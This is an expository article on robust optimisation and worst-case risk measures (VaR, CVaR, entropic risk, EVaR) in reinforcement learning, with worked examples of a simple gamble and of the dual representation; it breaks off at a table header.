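# Robust optimisation and worst-case risk measures in reinforcement learning

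## Rewards, policies and the sources of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In the standard version, the agent maximises its average reward and treats a single description of its surroundings as correct. Both can lead to poor decisions, because an average hides rare disasters and the description may be wrong. Risk measures, which come from mathematical finance, replace the average with a number that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Robust optimisation keeps the average but computes it under the least favourable description in a set. For a large class of risk measures, the two calculations are equivalent, and much of the work on cautious reinforcement learning relies on this equivalence.

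### Markov decision processes

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, the probability $P(s,a,s')$ of that move, and a distribution over starting states. The probabilities $P$ are the dynamics. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

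The summer-school lecture *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023) uses pest control on a farm as an example. The state records the pest population and the weather, the action is a choice of pesticide and dose, and the reward is the crop yield minus the cost of the pesticide. One run takes a year, no reliable simulator exists, and a failed crop can be catastrophic.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may consult the whole history and it may randomise, but the simplest policies are stationary and deterministic: they fix one action for each state. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum is the return,

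$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later rewards count for less. Alternatively, $1-\gamma$ can be read as the chance that the run ends at any given step, so $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to runs of about 100 steps on average. The return is random because the same policy earns different amounts in different years. Some authors use "return" to mean the average of this random quantity. The distinction matters because a risk measure acts on the random quantity, not only on its mean.

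The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return from that state onward. The best achievable values $V$ satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The equation can be solved by starting from any guess for $V$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Taking the maximising action in each state then gives a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Neither the convergence of this iteration nor the existence of such a policy is guaranteed when the objective is something other than expected return under known dynamics.

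### Learning values from samples

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires a table of $P$. Reinforcement learning methods work from observed transitions instead. The basic step, temporal-difference learning, nudges the estimate for a state towards what the agent has just seen:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big].$$

Suppose the current estimate for a state is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1 and lands in a state with an estimate of 6, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The observed target is $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, the estimate moves from 5 to 5.14. Over many visits the chance variation averages out. Q-learning does the same for pairs of states and actions, using the estimated value of the best next action in the target. Actor-critic methods learn values in this way and use them to adjust a separate policy. In large problems a neural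 network replaces the table. Model-based methods instead estimate the dynamics from the observed transitions and then plan as if the estimate were true.

All of these methods learn about whatever produced the data, so values learned from a simulator apply to that simulator. The nominal model is the single best-guess description of the dynamics, whether someone programmed it or fitted it to recorded data.

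### Three sources of uncertainty

A one-step problem is enough to separate the things that can go wrong. An agent can accept a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, or decline it and receive 0. The gamble has a mean of $9 - 5 = 4$, so an agent that maximises expected return accepts it.

Even if the probabilities are exactly right, one run in ten ends with a loss of 50. This randomness within a known model is called aleatory uncertainty, and no amount of data removes it. On the farm, it comes from the weather. Petrik shows three policies for the farm that have the same mean seasonal profit, $1,000, but very different spreads, so the standard objective ranks them equally.

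The figure of 0.1 may itself be wrong. If the true probability of loss is 0.2, the mean of the gamble is $8 - 10 = -2$ and the agent should have declined. The gamble breaks even when the probability of loss is one in six. This second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, is ignorance of which model is right, and data do reduce it. In the farm example, it concerns how the pests respond to the pesticide. Petrik points out that the model, though unknown, does not change, which makes the error more dangerous than its size suggests. Bad luck tends to cancel over many runs, but the effect of a wrong probability accumulates. A thousand independent plays gain about 4,000 if the chance of loss is 0.1, and lose about 2,000 if it is 0.2.

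The vocabulary varies between fields. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, follows decision analysts in using "uncertainty" for random quantities with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) assumes a decision maker who is "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". Such a person would take the gamble if sure that the probability was 0.1, but might refuse it otherwise.

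Other agents are the third source. Suppose a rival sets the probability of loss, within limits, and gains whatever the agent loses. The 0.1 is then the rival's decision, which can depend on the agent's policy. A rival who notices that the agent always accepts has a reason to raise it. Records of past play help only while the others keep behaving as before. A modeller can treat the others as a fixed source of randomness, which turns the problem back into one of chance, but whether that is a good model depends on whether they adapt. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes roughly this approach, applying its risk measures to a payoff that depends on a randomly drawn action.

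### The robust optimisation problem

Robust optimisation deals with ignorance of the model by replacing the nominal model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, a collection of dynamics that the agent regards as plausible. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\big[\text{return}\big],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies. Researchers often describe this as a game. The agent commits to a policy, and an imagined adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the model in $\mathcal{P}$ that makes the policy's expected return lowest. In the gamble, suppose the plausible loss probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.2. The adversary picks 0.2, accepting is worth −2, and the robust agent declines.

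Grand-Clément suggests building the uncertainty set from data, using intervals around the observed transition frequencies with widths that depend on the number of observations behind each one. If the procedure for building the set has a 95% probability of capturing the true dynamics, then with at least that probability the robust policy's true expected return is no lower than its computed worst case.

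A policy trained on a simulator may need this protection because small errors in the dynamics can become large errors in value. Suppose a walking robot falls with probability 0.01 at each step in simulation and 0.02 on real ground. This difference halves the average number of steps between falls, from 100 to 50. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a search for the policy with the highest simulated value will favour policies whose value the simulator overstates. Iyengar complained that practitioners computed policies as though the estimated dynamics were the true ones, which could seriously degrade performance.

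A small MDP from Grand-Clément's notes shows what a robust policy gains and loses. At a fork, the first action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise; the second action swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the fork. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and the nominal value of $p$ be 0.6. The nominal policy always takes the first action, for an expected return of 2.84, but its return falls to 1.89 if $p is actually 0.4$. Tossing a fair coin at each visit has an expected return of 2.37 whatever $p$ is. If $p$ may lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the coin toss has the best worst-case return of any policy that treats every visit alike. Compared with the nominal policy, its return is 0.47 lower if the nominal model is right and 0.47 higher if $p$ is 0.4.

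An agent with memory can sometimes do much better. Grand-Clément considers the case where $p$ is either 0 or 1 and the agent does not know which. The coin toss again earns 2.37. But an agent earns 4.29 if it tosses the coin only once, sees where its first move takes it, and then repeats the action or switches for good, because the first move reveals the model. A stationary policy is always good enough when the dynamics are known, but it may not be with a general uncertainty set.

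Two further difficulties have shaped the field. For a general uncertainty set, computing the worst case of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method handles every large instance in reasonable time. Robust policies are also often criticised as too cautious, a complaint that Osogami repeats in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (2012). If the uncertainty set for the gamble allowed every loss probability up to 1, the agent would refuse any bet that could lose. How cautious the policy is therefore depends on the size of the set, and choosing that size requires a way to measure how far one model is from another.

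### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The most common choice in this literature is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an alternative distribution $q$ and a nominal distribution $p$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

with natural logarithms and the convention that $0 \log 0 = 0$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the gamble, with a nominal loss probability of 0.1, an alternative loss probability of 0.2 gives

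$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.9} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.094 + 0.139 \approx 0.044.$$

| Alternative probability of losing 50 | Mean of the gamble | KL divergence from the nominal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nominal) | 4 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 0 | 0.021 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | −20 | 0.511 |
| 1 | −50 | 2.303 |

An agent that guards against every distribution within a divergence of 0.01 still accepts the gamble. If the limit is raised to 0.03, it declines, because the set then includes distributions worse than the break-even one, which has a divergence of 0.021.

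The divergence is the average amount by which one observation from $q$ raises the log-likelihood of $q$ relative to that of $p$. If the break-even model were true, a hundred plays would typically favour it over the nominal model by odds of only about 8 to 1. An agent with a modest set of records may therefore be unsure whether the gamble is worth taking.

Swapping the two distributions can change the KL divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For loss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, it is 0.511 in one direction and 0.368 in the other. It is also infinite whenever $q$ gives some probability to an outcome that $p$ rules out. An uncertainty set built from KL divergence therefore contains only models that reweight events the nominal model already allows. If tyres never burst in a driving simulator, they never burst in any model in the set, however large its radius, so the set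 cannot prepare the agent for a burst tyre.

### How the two theories met

MDPs date from operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, and Satia and Lave studied uncertain transition probabilities in 1973. The theory of risk measures began separately in finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have, and Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit them with starting the subject. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, extended the theory to the wider class of convex measures. Robust MDPs became an active field in the mid-2000s, when the journal version of Iyengar's report appeared (Iyengar, 2005). In 2012 Osogami wrote that robust and risk-sensitive MDPs had developed independently, and proved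 that certain problems of one kind were equivalent to problems of the other. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, interpreted conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, in terms of robustness. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures*, connected robust MDPs with risk measures applied anew at each step, and Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, proved an equivalence for convex risk measures in general.

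## What makes a risk measure convex or coherent

Almost any formula can turn a random return into a single number, as a risk measure does. The axioms rule out formulas that would make an agent act foolishly. They come from bank regulation, where Föllmer and Weber describe the number as a capital requirement, the amount of money that the holder of a risky position must add before a supervisor will accept it. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) applies the idea to robots by imagining an agency that licenses them and requires a deposit from each owner to cover the costs the robot may run up. The axioms are conditions that these deposits should satisfy.

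### Signs and levels

In finance, a risk measure gives the deposit required against a position, so lower is better. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, measure costs, so high outcomes are bad there too. Grand-Clément measures returns, and the formulas below follow that convention: $X$ and $Y$ are returns, $\rho(X)$ is the risk-adjusted value of $X$, and higher is better. If a bank must hold 30 against a position, the position's risk-adjusted value is −30. Changing the sign turns a convex function into a concave one, so Grand-Clément uses the term "concave" for the risk measures usually called "convex".

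Papers also define risk levels differently. Here a level of 0.05 means that the measure concentrates on roughly the worst 5% of outcomes, and a smaller level means more caution. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same scale, with the worst case at 0 and the mean at 1. *RASR* (2022) reverses the scale, so 0.05 means almost no caution.

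### The four axioms

Monotonicity requires that a return which is at least as good in every scenario gets at least as high a value:

$$X \ge Y \text{ in every scenario} \;\Rightarrow\; \rho(X) \ge \rho(Y).$$

Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, illustrate monotonicity with an insurance policy whose deductible equals the full value of the car. The buyer pays a premium and can never collect, so no sensible risk measure should favour the policy.

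The axiom excludes variance, probably the best-known measure of risk. The earlier gamble, which pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, has a variance of 324, while a certain loss of 50 has a variance of zero. An agent that minimises variance therefore prefers the certain loss, although the gamble never does worse and usually does better by 60. Subtracting a penalty for spread from the mean does not fix this. A free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so an agent that maximises mean minus standard deviation values it at −20 and throws it away. This happens because variance, as Petrik and Ghavamzadeh note, penalises unexpectedly high returns as well as unexpectedly low ones.

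Translation invariance requires that adding a sure amount $c$ to the return adds exactly $c$ to its value:

$$\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c.$$

This axiom puts the value in the same units as the reward. It also lets us read the value as a price, because $\rho(X - \rho(X)) = 0$. If the gamble is worth −30, a sure payment of 30 is just enough to make it acceptable. Variance fails this axiom as well, since adding a sure amount leaves it unchanged. Coache and Jaimungal report a consensus that any risk measure should satisfy these first two axioms.

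Convexity concerns mixtures of positions. For any share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda) Y) \;\ge\; \lambda \rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Y).$$

Splitting a stake between two risks must be worth at least the weighted average of their separate values. This axiom rules out measures that penalise diversification. It is easy to misread because "mixing" in reinforcement learning often means randomising between actions. In the axiom, the agent holds part of each position at once, so a good result on one can offset a bad result on the other. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them gets no such offset, and the axiom does not imply that the coin toss will help.

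Positive homogeneity requires that value scale with size:

$$\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda \rho(X) \quad \text{for all } \lambda \ge 0.$$

The fourth axiom, positive homogeneity, requires for example that doubling every outcome doubles the value. A measure that satisfies the first three axioms is convex, and one that satisfies all four is coherent. Artzner and colleagues defined the coherent class with a condition on sums in place of convexity. In the sign convention for returns, that condition is $\rho(X+Y) \ge \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$. Given positive homogeneity, the two conditions are equivalent.

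### Four measures and one gamble

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the return, the largest threshold that the return falls below with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup\{t : \Pr(X < t) \le \alpha\}.$$

At level 0.15 the gamble has a VaR of 10, because the return falls below 10 only when the agent loses, and the probability of losing is 0.1, which is less than 0.15. At any level below 0.1 the VaR drops to −50.

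Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It averages the quantiles up to $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du.$$

The worst 15% of the gamble consists of the 10% chance of losing 50 and 5% from the wins, so its average is $(0.1 \times (-50) + 0.05 \times 10)/0.15 = -30$.

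The splitting of the wins matters. A tempting shortcut is to average all outcomes at or below the VaR. For the gamble, that means averaging everything at or below 10, which is every outcome, so the shortcut gives the ordinary mean of 4. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, sorted out several such definitions that earlier authors had confused. The shortcut agrees with CVaR when the return has a continuous distribution, but in general it is not coherent. The version above is coherent for every distribution with a finite average loss, and it changes smoothly with the level, where VaR can jump. Acerbi and Tasche also prove that it equals

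$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_s \left\{ s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s - X,\, 0)\big]\right\},$$

which replaces the sorting of outcomes with a search over one number. At $s = 10$ the average shortfall is $0.1 \times 60 = 6$, and $10 - 6/0.15 = -30$ again.

Entropic risk uses every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight. Its parameter $\beta > 0$ sets the degree of caution:

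$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta X}\big].$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the average inside the logarithm is $0.9\,e^{-0.5} + 0.1\,e^{2.5} \approx 1.764$, and the value is about −11.4. The measure approaches the mean as $\beta$ approaches zero, and the worst case as $\beta$ grows.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) removes the choice of $\beta$ by searching over it, at a cost that depends on the level:

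$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\beta > 0}\left\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) + \frac{\log \alpha}{\beta}\right\}.$$

For the gamble at level 0.15, $\beta = 0.05$ gives −49.3 and $\beta = 0.2$ gives −48.0. The best $\beta$ is close to 0.08, where the two terms are about −22.1 and −23.7, so the EVaR is about −45.8. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) recommends EVaR partly as a good approximation to VaR and CVaR. EVaR is always at least as cautious as either, and the gap is wide for a return as lopsided as this one.

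The table compares the gamble with two ways of taking on twice as much risk: accepting two independent copies, or playing one copy for double stakes.

| Measure | One gamble | Two independent gambles | One gamble at double stakes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 8 | coherent |
| VaR, level 0.15 | 10 | −40 | 20 | not convex |
| CVaR, level 0.15 | −30 | −44 | −60 | coherent |
| Entropic risk, $\beta = 0.05$ | −11.4 | −22.7 | −54.4 | convex, not coherent |
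| EVaR, level 0.15 | −45.8 | −60.6 | −91.6 | coherent |

### Why VaR penalises diversification

Suppose two independent gambles each pay 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Together they pay 20 with probability 0.81, −40 with probability 0.18 and −100 with probability 0.01. At level 0.15, each gamble alone has a VaR of 10, because its chance of loss is below 0.15. The pair has a VaR of −40, because the chance of at least one loss is 0.19. A single gamble at double stakes has a VaR of 20. An agent that maximises VaR would therefore prefer the doubled gamble to the pair, even though the doubled gamble is ten times as likely to lose 100. CVaR at the same level reverses this ranking, giving −44 for the pair and −60 for the doubled gamble.

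VaR satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity, but it is not convex for every kind of return. Föllmer and Weber point out that VaR behaves as a convex measure when returns are jointly Gaussian and the level is at most one half. Convexity fails only for returns like those of the gamble, where a severe loss is just rare enough to fall outside the chosen level, and these are also the returns for which people most want a risk measure.

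A related defect of VaR is that it does not reflect the size of losses beyond the threshold. In an example from Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, an uninsured driver has a 7.5% chance of a minor accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of a major one costing $10,000. At level 0.05, the VaR is −$2,500 and the CVaR is −$3,250. If the major accident costs $1,000,000 instead, the VaR stays at −$2,500 while the CVaR falls to −$102,250. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, changed its guidelines for market risk from VaR to CVaR.

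### Should value scale with size?

Positive homogeneity is the most contested of the four axioms. Föllmer and Schied objected that a position's risk can grow faster than its size. A trader can sell a thousand shares at the market price, but selling ten million may push the price down. Under a coherent measure, if a position is acceptable then so is every multiple of it, however large, a property Föllmer and Weber call "questionable from a financial point of view".

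One could count the falling price as part of the return. If selling twice as many shares brings in less than twice the money, the larger position does not earn $2X$, so positive homogeneity does not apply to it. But Föllmer and Schied had a second reason for dropping it, which this argument does not address. Suppose the holder can offset risk by buying hedging assets, but only up to a limit. A small position can then be fully hedged and a large one cannot, so the capital requirement grows faster than the position. Even if the original measure is coherent, the measure that accounts for limited hedging is in general only convex. Föllmer and Schied therefore kept convexity and dropped positive homogeneity, as did Heath and, separately, Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin.

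A convex risk measure can let an agent take small bets and refuse large ones of the same kind, which is ordinary prudence but impossible under any coherent measure. Entropic risk with $\beta = 0.05$ is an example. A third of the gamble has a value of about 0.2, so the agent accepts it, but the full gamble has a value of −11.4, so the agent refuses it. At double stakes the value is −54.4, far below twice −11.4.

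Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity on the ground that multiplying all costs by a constant only changes the units. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh make the same argument with dollars and euros. Under entropic risk, if a programmer switches the rewards from dollars to cents and leaves $\beta$ at 0.05, the value of the gamble goes from −$11.4 to about −$49.5, nearly the worst case. This could easily happen by accident, because reinforcement learning practitioners routinely rescale rewards. Dividing $\beta$ by 100 restores the original value exactly, because $\beta$ has units of its own. The argument from units therefore supports converting $\beta$ along with the rewards, but it does not settle whether a bet that is actually twice as large should count as exactly twice as risky. EVaR needs no manual conversion because it searches for the best $\beta$, which halves when the stakes double.

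### Rewards that are not money

Translation invariance is easy to justify for money, since the owner can set aside a fixed sum to cover a loss. Majumdar and Pavone make this reliance on money explicit by starting their list of axioms with one that requires costs to be monetary. They contrast monetary costs with the abstract costs common in control engineering, such as the squared distance from a target.

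Many rewards in reinforcement learning are closer to the abstract kind. Suppose a drone gambles with units of battery charge and crashes if it runs out. It can survive a loss of 50 units if it has 200 in reserve, but not if it has 40. Whether it gambles should therefore depend on the reserve, but a translation-invariant measure applied to charge leads to the same choice in both cases. The designer can fix this by adding a crash penalty to the reward, which means deciding how many units of charge a crash is equivalent to losing. The axiom is then reasonable again, but only because someone has put all the outcomes on one scale. Where nobody can defend such a scale, the deposit interpretation means little, and the axiom is mainly a mathematical convenience.

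In a discounted run that never ends, adding a constant $b$ to each reward adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the return with certainty, so the ranking of policies under a translation-invariant measure does not change. If runs can end early, as when a robot falls, the total added is uncertain because it depends on how long the robot stays up, and the ranking can change.

### How this differs from expected utility

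Economists have long modelled caution by having an agent maximise $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, where the utility function $u$ rises more slowly as outcomes improve. This transforms the outcomes but keeps their probabilities, whereas CVaR reweights the original outcomes.

Entropic risk belongs to both the expected-utility and risk-measure traditions. With $u(x) = -e^{-\beta x}$, it is the sure amount that has the same expected utility as the gamble, so maximising it also maximises expected utility. Most utility functions do not give a translation-invariant measure. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility of wealth refuses the gamble if it owns 60, because the gamble is then equivalent to a sure loss of about 2.4. If it owns 1,000, it accepts, because the gamble is equivalent to a sure gain of about 3.8. This dependence on wealth is an advantage for the drone, because its response to risk then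 depends on how much loss it can withstand.

CVaR, by contrast, can produce choices that no utility function allows. At level 0.15, an agent that maximises CVaR prefers a certain loss of 25 to the gamble, because −25 is better than −30. Suppose the agent now faces this choice only with probability 0.1, and otherwise receives 10. Planning to gamble gives −50 with probability 0.01 and 10 otherwise, for a CVaR of 6. Planning to take the certain loss gives a CVaR of about −13.3. The agent now prefers the gamble, although the two options have not changed. Expected utility rules out such reversals by its independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third one, in the same proportions, cannot change their order. CVaR violates the axiom because the weight it gives to an outcome depends on which other outcomes are possible.

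Many would count that against CVaR, but expected utility also has drawbacks, some of them practical. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh object that utilities are hard to elicit, complicate optimisation and do not explain how people behave. A manager can say what "the average of the worst 5% of seasons" means, but may struggle to choose the curvature of $u$. Majumdar and Pavone worry that reshaping costs until a robot looks careful is "cost function hacking", which can make the robot behave irrationally. They also cite experiments in which people avoid bets with unknown odds, a pattern that expected utility under a single set of probabilities cannot represent.

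The two approaches can also be combined. Föllmer and Weber trace how economists relaxed the classical axioms of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage to allow for unknown probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler's version keeps the utility function $u$ but replaces the expectation of utility with a coherent risk measure, and a later version by Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini uses a convex one. In these theories, the shape of $u$ represents dislike of variable outcomes, and the risk measure represents distrust of the probabilities.

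## Why a coherent risk measure is a worst-case average

Every coherent risk measure is the highest average loss under any of a set of alternative probability distributions, even though none of the axioms that define coherence refers to alternative models. Artzner and colleagues proved this, and Föllmer and Schied extended the result to convex risk measures. A risk measure can therefore represent distrust of a model.

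### The dual representation

The theorem is easiest to state when the return depends on finitely many outcomes. Outcome $i$ has nominal probability $p_i$ and return $x_i$, and an alternative distribution $q$ gives the average return $\mathbb{E}_q[X] = \sum_i q_i x_i$. In the version that Grand-Clément gives for returns, every convex risk measure has a penalty function $D$, which assigns a number or $+\infty$ to each distribution, such that

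$$\rho(X) = \min_{q}\,\big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X] + D(q)\big\}.$$

Every coherent risk measure has a nonempty, closed and convex set of distributions $\mathcal{Q}$, its risk envelope, such that

$$\rho(X) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\, \mathbb{E}_q[X].$$

Both formulas describe an imagined adversary who picks the distribution that leaves the agent worst off. Under a convex measure, the adversary may pick any distribution $q$, but doing so reduces the agent's loss by $D(q)$. Under a coherent measure, the adversary may pick only distributions inside the envelope, and there is no such reduction.

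Conversely, as Zhang and colleagues note, a formula of the first kind defines a convex risk measure if the penalty is bounded below and finite for at least one distribution. Monotonicity and translation invariance hold for each average $\mathbb{E}_q$ and still hold after taking the minimum. Convexity holds because the adversary must choose one distribution for the whole mixture, whereas it could choose a different one for each of two separate positions and do at least as much damage.

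If there are infinitely many outcomes, the theorem also needs a continuity condition called the Fatou property (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024).

### Where the penalty comes from

A return on $m$ outcomes is a list of $m$ numbers, so a risk measure is a function on $m$-dimensional space. In the convention for returns, its graph is shaped like a dome. At any point of a dome one can lay a flat plane that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else, so the dome is the lower boundary of all the planes above it. A plane with slopes $q_1, \dots, q_m$ and height $D$ at the origin has the equation $\sum_i q_i x_i + D$. The lowest such plane that stays above the dome has height

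$$D(q) = \sup_X \big\{\rho(X) - \mathbb{E}_q[X]\big\}.$$

Taking the minimum over all these planes recovers $\rho$. Up to signs, $D$ is the conjugate of $\rho$, and this minimum is the conjugate of $D$. Coache and Jaimungal set out the same two steps for costs.

The axioms leave only planes whose slopes are probabilities, meaning that they are nonnegative and sum to one. Adding $c$ to every outcome raises $\rho(X)$ by $c$ and $\sum_i q_i x_i$ by $c\sum_i q_i$. Unless the slopes sum to one, a suitable $c$ makes the gap between the two arbitrarily large, so $D(q)$ is infinite and the plane does not affect the minimum. Monotonicity rules out negative slopes. If $q_i$ is negative, raising $x_i$ never lowers $\rho(X)$ but lowers $\sum_i q_i x_i$ without limit, so $D(q)$ is again infinite.

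Positive homogeneity then removes every intermediate penalty. Under this axiom, doubling a return doubles the gap $\rho(X) - \mathbb{E}_q[X]$. If the gap is positive for even one return, scaling that return up makes it infinite. If it is never positive, its largest value is zero, which it reaches at the return that always pays nothing. The penalty is therefore either zero or infinite, and the envelope consists of the distributions with penalty zero:

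$$\mathcal{Q} = \big\{q : \rho(X) \le \mathbb{E}_q[X] \text{ for every } X\big\}.$$

The formula for $D$ gives the penalty $D(q)$ as the largest amount by which the agent values any return above its average under $q$. By translation invariance, $D(q)$ is also the largest average loss under $q$ on any return the agent would accept. *ρ-arbitrage and ρ-consistent pricing for star-shaped risk measures* (2022) describes the penalty as determining "how seriously we treat probabilistic models".

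### CVaR: a cap on each probability

For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the envelope is

$$\mathcal{Q} = \{q : q_i \le p_i/\alpha \text{ for every } i\},$$

so no probability may rise by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. The adversary's best plan is to give the worst outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. By then the adversary has used up outcomes with a total nominal probability of exactly $\alpha$, so the result is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$.

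The gamble pays 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. At a level of 0.15, the adversary can raise the probability of loss to $0.1/0.15 = 2/3$, which makes the average $\tfrac13 \times 10 - \tfrac23 \times 50 = -30$, the same value as before. At any level of 0.1 or below, the adversary can make the loss certain.

The caps also explain why CVaR is higher for two independent gambles (−44) than for one at double stakes (−60). For the pair, the adversary can raise the probability of losing 100 from its nominal 0.01 to only 1/15, whereas at double stakes it can raise that probability to 2/3.

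*Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) notes that the penalty function is not unique in general. The formula for $D$ gives the smallest penalty, and so the largest envelope. In the gamble, the CVaR envelope contains every loss probability from 0 to 2/3. The average is linear in that probability, so the adversary only needs the two endpoints. A robust agent with just two models, one in which loss is impossible and one in which it has probability 2/3, therefore makes the same choices among bets on these two outcomes as an agent that maximises CVaR, although neither model is the nominal one.

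### Entropic risk: a price on divergence

For entropic risk, the penalty is the KL divergence from the nominal distribution, divided by $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) = \min_q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X] + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}.$$

Kuhn and colleagues trace the underlying formula to Donsker and Varadhan (1983). To derive it, define a tilted distribution $q^*$ that multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{-\beta x_i}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Writing out the logarithms gives, for every $q$,

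$$\mathbb{E}_q[X] + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last term is zero when $q = q^*$ and positive otherwise, so the adversary chooses the tilted distribution and the agent's value is the entropic risk.

With $\beta = 0.05$, tilting raises the probability of loss in the gamble from 0.1 to about 0.69. The average return falls to −31.4, and adding the adversary's divergence penalty of 20.1 gives a total of −11.4 after rounding. Doubling the stakes raises the tilted probability of loss to 0.98, because the same shift in probability now lowers the average return by twice as much for the same penalty. Under CVaR, the probability would stay at 2/3 whatever the stakes.

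A finite penalty also limits how much the agent will risk losing. The model in which loss is certain has a KL divergence of $\log 10$ from the nominal model, so its penalty is $20 \log 10 \approx 46$. This agent will therefore refuse a 10% chance of losing more than 46, however large the prize. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.15 will accept a 10% chance of a loss of any size if the prize is at least twice as large.

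### EVaR: a limit on divergence

EVaR replaces the price with a limit. Its envelope is a KL ball around the nominal distribution:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \{q : \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \le -\log \alpha\}.$$

Substituting the KL form of entropic risk into the definition of EVaR shows why:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\beta > 0}\, \min_q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_q[X] + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - (-\log\alpha)\big]\Big\}.$$

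The adversary's objective loses $1/\beta$ for each unit of divergence above $-\log\alpha$ and gains $1/\beta$ for each unit below it. For any rate $1/\beta$, the adversary does at least as well as it would if $-\log\alpha$ were a strict limit. The search over $\beta$ finds the rate at which the two problems have the same optimal value.

At level 0.15 the allowance is 1.897, which is enough to raise the probability of loss to 0.93, giving an average of −45.8. If no probability rises by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$, then no logarithm in the KL divergence exceeds $-\log\alpha$, so their average does not either. The EVaR envelope therefore contains the CVaR envelope, which is why EVaR is never less cautious than CVaR at the same level.

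The table shows the adversary's options in the gamble, with $\beta = 0.05$ for entropic risk and a level of 0.15 for the other two.

| Probability of losing 50 | Mean | Entropic penalty | Mean plus penalty | In the CVaR envelope? | In the EVaR envelope? |
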